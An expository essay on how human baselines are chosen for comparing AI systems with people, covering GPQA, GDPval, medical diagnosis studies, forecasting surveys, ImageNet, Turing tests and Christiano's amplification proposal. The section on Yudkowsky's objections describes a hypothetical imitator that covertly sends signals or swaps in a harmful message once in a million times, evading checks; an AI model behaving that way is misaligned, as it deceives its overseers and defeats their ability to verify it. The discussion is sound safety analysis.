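The model has a higher average than any of the three people and outscores each of them in two of the three fields. It still scores below the bottom row in every field, but only a team could achieve that row's results, and only if every question reached the right member. The combined standard is therefore reasonable for asking whether AI could outdo a large institution or humanity as a whole, but poor for asking whether AI is as capable as a person. It also gives people an advantage that machines don't get, since AGI Society and others would not credit one AI system with what another had done.

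### Specialists in their own fields

GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, uses a version of this combined standard. Its designers wanted questions that people couldn't answer by searching the web, so they tested each question on specialists who had, or were studying for, a PhD in its field, and on skilled people from outside the field who could use the web.

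Specialists scored 65% and outsiders 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, which also summarizes other benchmarks. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, only nine points below the outsiders. The 31-point gap between specialists and outsiders is good evidence that the questions required specialist knowledge.

Models have since overtaken the specialists. Romero and colleagues put specialists at about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and the leading models at 85% to 88%. Those figures date from April 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and its current rivals.

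The specialists' score comes from people answering questions in their own fields, and nobody is a specialist in all three sciences. If the questions were evenly divided among the sciences, a typical specialist who took the whole test might score 65% on a third of it and 34% on the rest, or about 44% overall. A model that scores 85% is therefore 15 to 20 points above specialists in their own fields, and its score is nearly twice what one of them might get on the full test. Both comparisons are fair, but only the first is with people who all know the subject they are tested on.

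### Experienced professionals

Answering exam questions is a small part of most jobs. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tests models on the things professionals produce, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose 44 occupations within them that account for a large share of wages and consist mostly of digital work.

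Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor and listing the inputs and outputs. The professionals needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI also required a record of recognition, promotion and management, so the reference population is probably more skilled than typical members of each profession.

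For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the human's work and the models' work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported much higher figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
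| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

When ties count as wins, a score of 50% doesn't reliably indicate equal performance. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 60% of the time. GPT-5.5's score is well above 60%.

The score also isn't a percentile. A model could win 85% of comparisons by always beating 85% of professionals and always losing to the rest, or by beating every professional on 85% of tasks, which would make it better than all of them. GDPval has only one human answer to each task, so its results can't show which is true.

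Professional judgments also vary. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favored the model. The graders may also have recognized some models by their style. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

A model that matches a professional's work on these tasks can't necessarily replace the professional, because the tasks came with full instructions and needed no conversation with colleagues or clients. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A win rate also counts every loss equally. Experts rated most of GPT-5's losses as acceptable but weaker than the human's work, or as no loss at all. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic,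 a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

Someone also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the gain in speed when a professional tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

speedup = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. It worked 90 times faster than a professional, but the speedup was only 1.12 after counting the time to check its work and redo it when needed. If GPT-5.5 worked as fast as GPT-5 and every win or tie were usable, its 84.9% rate of wins and ties would raise the speedup to about 2.3, and most of the remaining time would go to review.

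The choice of tasks matters even more. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index also compares AI with paid professionals, but on freelance projects such as architecture, video and animation, and 3D design. It counts a project as automated when human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 automated 6.3% of projects and the best model, Claude Fable 5, automated 15.8%. GPT-5.5 equaled or beat professionals on 84.9% of one set of tasks and 6.3% of another.

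Newer models are harder to compare with professionals. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026. Artificial Analysis runs the latest models on GDPval tasks but compares them only with each other. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which on the usual Elo formula means that graders would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The ranking includes no humans, so it doesn't show whether either model matches a professional.

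In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". That month the research group Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Generalists, specialists and teams of doctors

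On October 22, 2026, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study that compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The AI also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

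An earlier version of the study shows how much the conditions under which humans are tested can matter. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases, while the 21 physicians, all generalists, scored 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians had worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. In the later version, the AI's score hardly changed, but the human score rose to 36%, reducing the AI's advantage from a factor of 4.3 to 2.3. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the rise, although differences between the doctors or the cases may have contributed.

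A generalist who can't explain a patient's illness would normally refer the patient to a specialist. Specialists would probably do better than generalists on hard cases in their own fields, which would narrow the AI's lead. But a tester who assigns each case to the right specialist reveals part of the answer. A doctor who knows that a case of unexplained fever was assigned to a rheumatologist will think first of rheumatic diseases. A fairer test would let the generalist decide whom to consult and count a bad referral as a human error.

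MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), so its closest human equivalent is arguably a team of doctors. If five doctors each had a 36% chance of solving a hard case, and their chances were independent, at least one would find the answer in about 89% of cases (1 − 0.64⁵), compared with the AI's 83%. A real team would do worse than this, because doctors tend to fail on the same cases and because the team would have to recognize the right answer among five suggestions. The 89% is an upper limit for five such doctors working separately, and only an experiment could show how close a team would come to it.

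The simulated panel may also matter less than it seems. The physician Yesil (2026) concluded in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that the underlying language models still account for most of the system's performance.

The most useful comparison depends on who would otherwise treat the patient. Microsoft chose the right reference population for a clinic with no specialist nearby, and the result on typical cases is more relevant there. A large hospital would need to know how the AI compares with its specialists working together. Both would also need evidence from real patients, whom doctors can examine and talk to.

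### All tasks and all occupations

The wording of a standard can also change when people expect AI to meet it. In fall 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others the same about every occupation, a milestone they called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts were:

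| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for the two milestones are 69 years apart, although they should be close together. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. A similar gap appeared in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 survey gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

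Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have included physical work in occupations but not in tasks, or ignored the instruction to set adoption aside. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

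The way respondents gave their dates also affected the results. Half named the years by which they saw a given chance, such as 50%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. A looser definition doesn't always produce an earlier date. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the 50% date for "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently" was 2060, the same as in the 2022 survey, which left out the word "almost". Different people answered the two surveys, so this is only weak evidence that the word made no difference.

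Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance that AI could do every task moved 13 years closer. That is a large change for one year, but less than a fifth of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. These researchers may not have had a single date for human-level AI in mind, and a headline that quotes only one of the two dates gives a false impression of their views. Some of the forecasts may also have been too cautious. Respondents expected it to take 27 years for AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years after the survey, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

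### The superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project chose a much narrower milestone for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that completes coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies at that speed for every human research engineer it has.

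For a company with 500 research engineers, this means 15,000 copies. Each would finish in one hour a task that takes the best engineer 30 hours. If the work could be divided perfectly, the copies would together do as much as 450,000 people as good as that engineer (30 × 30 × 500).

The definition specifies most of what "better than human workers" leaves unclear. The reference person is the best engineer at one company, and the speed and maximum cost are fixed. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run, so a system could qualify without being a good researcher. But it must be able to do coding tasks in any area where the company's researchers have expertise. No single engineer has that range, so the definition uses one person as the standard for speed and the whole staff as the standard for breadth.

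Whether a model counts as a superhuman coder also depends on the company. If a company doubles its computing budget, 5% of that budget will run twice as many copies of the model, and if it doubles its number of engineers, it needs twice as many copies. The same model could therefore qualify at a company with few engineers and many chips but fall short at a rival with the opposite mix. This suits the definition's purpose, which was to forecast how much AI will speed up research at a leading company. To compare two models, a tester would also have to fix the number of engineers and the amount of computing power.

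In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecast with a simpler milestone, the "Automated Coder", which it summarized as the full automation of coding. It expected this stage three to five years later than it had before, and attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

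## One person's output as the standard

The definition of a superhuman coder uses one company's best engineer as its standard of speed. An AI system meets a narrower standard, based entirely on one particular person, if it does a task as well as that person would in a stated time, such as one working day.

"As well as" can mean several things here. Suppose Maria, an economist at a finance ministry, has a day to write a briefing on a proposed tax, and a model writes one too.

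- **Indistinguishable output** means that a judge who reads both briefings can't tell which is Maria's.
- **Equal value** means that graders rate the two briefings equally highly, even if the style gives the author away.
- **Equal progress** means that the ministry's work on the tax goes as well with the model's briefing as with Maria's.

A model that copies Maria's style but gets the figures wrong could satisfy the first and fail the other two. Two equally good briefings could also lead to different results if, for example, Maria can explain next week why she left out an estimate and the model can't.

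*A moral Turing test* shows that people can value outputs equally even when they can tell them apart. Participants read justifications for moral and nonmoral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time. Yet they had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the model's. They also agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. A test of whether outputs are equally valuable should therefore hide who wrote them, and if the style reveals the author, the model's ratings will probably be too low.

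### Matches against champions

The best-known comparisons between AI and one person are matches. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against Deep Blue, an IBM computer, with two hours for each side's first 40 moves. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were draws. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods.

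Few claims about AI specify the person, the time and the rules as fully as the claim that Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. The result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Nor does it depend on how human the machine's moves looked, though Kasparov suspected after the second game that a person had helped it.

The matches are weaker as measurements of ability. If two players are equally strong, each game that isn't a draw is like a coin toss, and either player has a 50% chance of winning at least two out of three. Deep Blue's two wins to one are thus very weak evidence of which side was stronger, and Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. AlphaGo's result is better evidence, but a player as strong as Lee would still win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time (6/32). Later programs clearly surpassed the best human players in both chess and Go.

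Chess and Go also have ratings that rank players by years of competition, so a result against one player helps predict results against the others. A machine that holds its own against Kasparov would beat nearly everyone else. Most work, such as the tax briefings economists write, has no such ranking.

### ImageNet's human error rate

ImageNet is a set of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In its best-known contest, a model had five guesses to name the object in each photo, choosing from 1,000 categories, and it made an error if none of the five was right. People often quote a human error rate of about 5%. In 2015, Microsoft researchers built a model with a lower error rate and announced that it had surpassed human-level performance.

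The figure came mainly from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, compared two annotators who had learned many of the categories with GoogLeNet, a leading model of that year:

| | Annotator A1 | Annotator A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Images labeled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

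GoogLeNet was 1.7 points worse than A1 and 6.2 points better than A2, so whether it had reached human level depended on which annotator was the standard. The annotators differ by 7 points, which the choice of images doesn't explain, since the standard error is about 0.6 points for A1 and 2 points for A2. Practice probably explains much of the gap, since A1 had trained on 500 images and A2 on 100. A1's score measured A1's performance precisely, but it isn't a precise estimate of how people in general perform.

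Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the error of an "optimistic" human, who is counted as wrong only when A1 and A2 are both wrong. On 204 images, this error was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Labels from two people therefore gave three human error rates, and the highest was five times the lowest.

The correct answers were uncertain too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabeled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. These figures can't be subtracted directly from A1's 5.1% error rate, because A1 and A2 labeled a different set of images and having five guesses helps when a photo contains several objects. But some of the answers counted as A1's errors may well have been right.

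Researchers still use single annotators and have found ways to check their accuracy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used one annotator to check the labels in more difficult image sets and to label control images with known answers. It estimated that about 36% of the images in one set, ImageNet-Hard, had wrong labels, using the annotator's judgments for part of the set and the relabeling by Volkov and colleagues for the rest. Correcting for the annotator's mistakes on the controls raised the estimate to 44%. The method is cheap, but it needs questions with known answers, which a tax briefing doesn't have.

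### The case for naming a person

The argument for this standard rests on three premises. First, one person's output is a definite target, whereas "skilled adults" leaves open how much skill is enough. Second, the output is work that somebody can use, unlike a percentile. Third, the tester doesn't have to sample a population, the step that caused most of the trouble in attempts to use all of humanity as the reference. If these premises hold, a claim that an AI matches Maria is easier to test and harder to dispute than a claim that it matches economists.

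Maria's work varies, so naming her as the standard makes the target less definite than it seems. Suppose graders score her briefings at 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points from day to day. A model that always scores 70 would beat her on about half her days. Her average is a fair target, and averaging the scores of nine briefings would estimate it with a standard error of about 3.3 points (10/√9).

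Those nine briefings are hard to get because Maria can't write the same briefing twice without remembering the first attempt, whereas a tester can return a model to exactly the same state and run it nine times on one task. Maria needs nine different tasks, so differences in her scores could come from good and bad days or from easy and hard subjects. She also gets better with practice, as image annotators do, so a claim that a model performs "as well as Maria" should include a date. The machine may change too. IBM's engineers adjusted Deep Blue between games, and IBM retired it after the match, so nobody could repeat the match with either side unchanged.

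A model that matches one person's output produces usable work only if that person does. If the standard is what a beginner can write in an hour, a model can meet it with a program too poor to use. Even good work may not fit into a project as a person's would, because it may contain different mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best vision models had become more accurate than people on most of its sets of distorted images, but that people and models made mistakes on different images. Most of the models made mistakes on the same images as each other.

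The pattern of errors matters when several workers check one another. Suppose three people label every image, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong 2.8% of the time. If three models replace them and are all wrong on the same 10% of images, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, even though each model is as accurate as the person it replaced.

The tester can skip sampling only while the claim is about Maria. To conclude that the model could replace other economists, the tester has to sample them to find out how Maria compares, because nobody can tell from one person's score how much people differ.

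People's abilities are uneven, so a model could also match Maria on tax but be far from her level on forecasting. If the tester picks only the tasks she is best at, the benchmark compares the model with a single specialist. Maria's familiarity with the work can also make her much faster than an equally skilled stranger.

One person's output works best as the standard when the decision is about that person. If a ministry wants to know whether a model could take over the briefings written by Maria, one of its economists, a comparison with the average economist is of little use. The ministry should compare several weeks of her work with the model's and see how the project goes with each. Almost any broader claim still requires sampling more people, so using one person doesn't avoid that work.

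### Imitation and ability

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now called the Turing test, tests whether a judge can distinguish a machine's conversational output from a person's. Critics have called it both too easy, because judges are fallible, and too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

On October 26, 2026, the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the largest recent version. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, and 1,916 human judges then decided whether answers came from a person or a machine. The researchers summarized the results as

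detectability = ½ × [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

where p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human, and p(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they called machine. Judges who can't tell the difference score 0.5, and perfect judges score 1. The human judges were close to 0.5 on every task, according to the figures in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of September 2025:

| Task | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | Detectability |
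|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Associating words | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming an image's main color | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Predicting eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

Success at imitation had little to do with ability. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on the usual measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing as human. In conversation, the older chatbot Blenderbot was slightly harder to detect than ChatGPT-3.5, a far more capable system. When Blenderbot talked with other AI systems, judges called it human 67% of the time, more often than they recognized conversations between two people (64%). Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a picture of a mostly hidden dog. If people mistake it for a wolf, a model has to make the same mistake to imitate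 them well, and correctly answering "dog" would reveal that it is a machine.

Whether machine output was indistinguishable from human output also depended on the judge. A simple classifier that read only the captions, without the images, recognized 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for another classifier to detect, although it was the hardest for people. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they had trained on examples and most of the human judges had not.

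Most judges in the study read finished answers and could not ask questions. In a live version, people questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for up to 20 exchanges and told them apart every time. They could not do this with Llama 3 when its safeguards were disabled, though they did better in longer conversations. These models are now old, and newer ones are probably harder to tell from a person, but the finding that good imitators and capable systems are different sets doesn't depend on the models' age.

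In a study published in May 2026, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*. If the judges had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been 50%, so they were noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The models did better when the researchers told them to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants, an instruction that makes a model more convincing but no better at writing briefings.

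Some researchers would drop the comparison. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an August article in *Science* which argues that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI, long after researchers stopped using the test as a benchmark. The article proposes no longer asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. Those verbs correspond closely to indistinguishable output, equal value and equal progress, so the criticism covers every version of the standard. It has less force for an employer, who may still have to decide whether to replace somebody.

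### A person with one day as a building block

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, had another reason to think about one person with limited time. Paul Christiano wanted to define how a very powerful AI system should behave. He thought it should be more capable than people and have better judgment, so he didn't want it just to imitate them or do what looks good to them. Writing down everything people want would be a massive project.

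Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, proposed starting with something weak but acceptable, such as a person thinking for an hour, and defining a procedure that improves it. In his example, someone has 20 seconds to answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, with help from a system that can't answer the question on its own. The person asks the system how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

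The standard can be extended in stages, starting with what a person can do in one day with ordinary tools. At the next stage, the person can also put questions to helpers who each have a day, and later those helpers get helpers of their own. If each person consults ten helpers and there are three layers of helpers, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 days of work, though nobody works for more than one day. Christiano called the unlimited version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same machine. No computer could run HCH in full, but he used it to define precisely what a person would conclude after thinking a question through properly.

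The one-day limit was partly practical, because an AI system that learns to imitate people needs many recorded examples, and there would be too few if each took a month. Christiano described the exact length as arbitrary. The later idea of t-AGI also uses a time limit but compares the system with experts in general.

Christiano counted one system as at least as good as another if "we are at least as happy with" it in any situation likely to arise. This is a very strict form of equal value, because it applies to every situation rather than to the average. Many pairs of people can't be ranked by this rule, since each knows things the other doesn't. A model that outperformed Maria at everything except knowledge of her office would not count as at least as good as her.

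*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. Some tasks are too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge, so the method combines solutions to easier subproblems and trains the system on the result. The system learned complex behavior efficiently, but only on algorithmic problems, which divide into steps more neatly than most human work.

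Christiano had already described a much harder case, in which the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity and the person has never seen calculus. One day may not be long enough for anyone to learn the theory, so the copies would have to write a correct book that none of them understands.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that this could work. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains his objections and Christiano's replies. He asked how people who can get from arithmetic to algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real grasp of calculus. They might do it by following the steps of a program, as a person could follow rules for answering in Chinese without knowing the language.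 But then their good intentions would not affect the result, because none of them would know what the whole program was doing.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He planned to combine the parts in ways that add ability without adding harmful goals. He thought the underlying dispute was about how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. Anyone who infers from a model's success on one-day tasks that many copies could complete a year-long project faces the same question.

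Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats Shusaku, a great Go player of the 19th century, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. AlphaGo fits this argument, since it beat Lee Sedol without having to play like him. Christiano said he totally agreed, and that this was why his plan didn't rely on perfect imitation.

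Yudkowsky thought the kind of imperfection mattered most for safety. An imitation identical to Christiano except for an IQ five points lower would be nearly as trustworthy as he is. An imitation that merely passed the Turing test would offer no such assurance, because it could differ from him in any way that a judge can't detect. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also secretly sends phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else.

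Rare differences would also take a lot of work to find. Yudkowsky imagined an imitator that replaces a person's real message with a harmful one once in a million times. It must give the real messages slightly too low a probability, so it predicts the person slightly worse than an honest imitator does. Each comparison with the real person multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.999999. After a million comparisons, the odds are still about 37% of what they were, and reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million. Each comparison uses a day of somebody's work, so seven million would take 28,000 years of labor at 250 working days a year. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator. By then, however, he had become pessimistic about the broader approach of training many imitators and checking them against each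 other.

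## Giving people and models the same test

To compare people and a model fairly, a tester gives both the same questions, instructions, tools, practice and number of attempts, and scores both by the same rule. The tester also needs a serious effort from both. Even a small mismatch in these conditions can change which scores higher.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured this for questions about pictures, which they took from ten benchmarks. They varied how long people saw each picture and whether people read the question before it appeared. Average human accuracy was:

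| When people read the question | Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | Picture shown for as long as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the picture | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Before the picture as well | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people who glimpsed the picture and then read the question, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and took their time. Kang and colleagues recommend the slower version for comparisons because it is closest to how testers usually run models.

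The match still isn't exact, because people saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people scored only 60.6% even with the question in advance and unlimited time, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two scores come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, but much of the gap is probably because people couldn't make out the details on the screen.

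The answer format matters because it changes how often a guess succeeds. Kang and colleagues cut every question to two possible answers. When they restored the original choices, up to five per question, on 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Giving people two choices and a model five would therefore give people a large advantage.

Extra attempts can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 50% of its attempts and a person on 70%. If the tester lets the model try five times and keeps its best answer, the model succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), provided its attempts are independent and the tester can recognize the right answer. The model then seems far better than the person, but the person would succeed 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵) with five attempts under the same conditions.

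### What reports leave out

Readers often can't check whether people and models were tested under the same conditions. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. They point out that the studies may have been careful even though the papers don't show it.

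Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025 and gave guidance on how to run and report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the review for several common faults: samples are often too small, testers sometimes shorten or alter the human version of a test to save money, and some reports call a model "above human average" without specifying how expert those humans were. It also cites their advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance.

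STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report that includes a human baseline should give:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them;
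- their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test;
- the time and resources people had, how the testers motivated them, and how long they actually spent on a typical question.

If there is no baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as danger thresholds chosen by a panel of experts.

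If the experts in the baseline don't try hard, their score is too low and the model seems more dangerous than it is, while a model that the testers use badly seems safer than it is. STREAM therefore also asks for details of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and training to get a model to show its full ability.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a weak study can do well if it is reported candidly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three included some recommended details, but not consistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

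### How many people a baseline needs

Testers usually express the uncertainty in a baseline as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true average of the whole reference population in 95% of random samples. For n people whose scores have a standard deviation of s, it is

average ± t × s / √n

where t is a multiplier that is larger for smaller groups, because a few scores also give a poor estimate of the spread. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the intervals are:

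| People | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | ±19 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±11 points |
| 30 | 2.05 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 1.98 | ±3 points |

Suppose again that professionals average 65% on a test and a model scores 70%. If the baseline comes from five professionals, the true average for the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 84%. With 30 professionals, the range is 59% to 71%, which still includes the model's score. The tester would need nearly 40 professionals to rule out a tie, and more if the model's score varies from run to run.

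Few testers can recruit that many specialists. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented report in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Even with this baseline, a tester could not conclude that a model scoring 70% was better than experts in general, because 70% falls within the interval.

A larger sample doesn't correct for people who aren't trying. Suppose a fifth of the participants click at random on four-option questions and average 25%, while the rest average 80%. The overall average is 69%, so a model that scores 75% seems to beat people. Testing a thousand participants would make the confidence interval very narrow, but the average would be just as misleading.

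### Performance and competence

Participants who click at random know more than their scores suggest. Psychologists describe this as a difference between competence, which is what a person, animal or machine knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

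Boredom, tiredness and poor equipment are the usual obstacles when testing people. Unlike people, an algorithm can repeat the same task many times without its performance dropping from fatigue, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes. Testers can offer pay and breaks, and use attention checks. Kang and colleagues, for example, included only people who failed at most two of eight checks.

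Models can underperform too. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

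Firestone suggests several ways to make such comparisons fairer, such as giving the machine a human limitation. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier call it a dog. Researchers looked for changes that would still fool classifiers after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The changes they found also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least at a brief glance. The limits of human eyesight therefore explained part of what had seemed a deep difference between human and machine vision.

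Testers can also give people the same limitation as a machine. Some classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from a short list of the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

Testing people and models under identical conditions would sometimes be misleading, and each then needs its own version of the test. Psychologists who study how rodents and people learn from rewards use different rewards for each. Similarly, a cash bonus can make a person try harder but has no obvious equivalent for a model. The nearest thing to a well-motivated participant is a system that the testers have prompted and set up well.

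A model's defenders can misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming any failure on the test conditions. Researchers can check that explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. For example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language.

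### The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3

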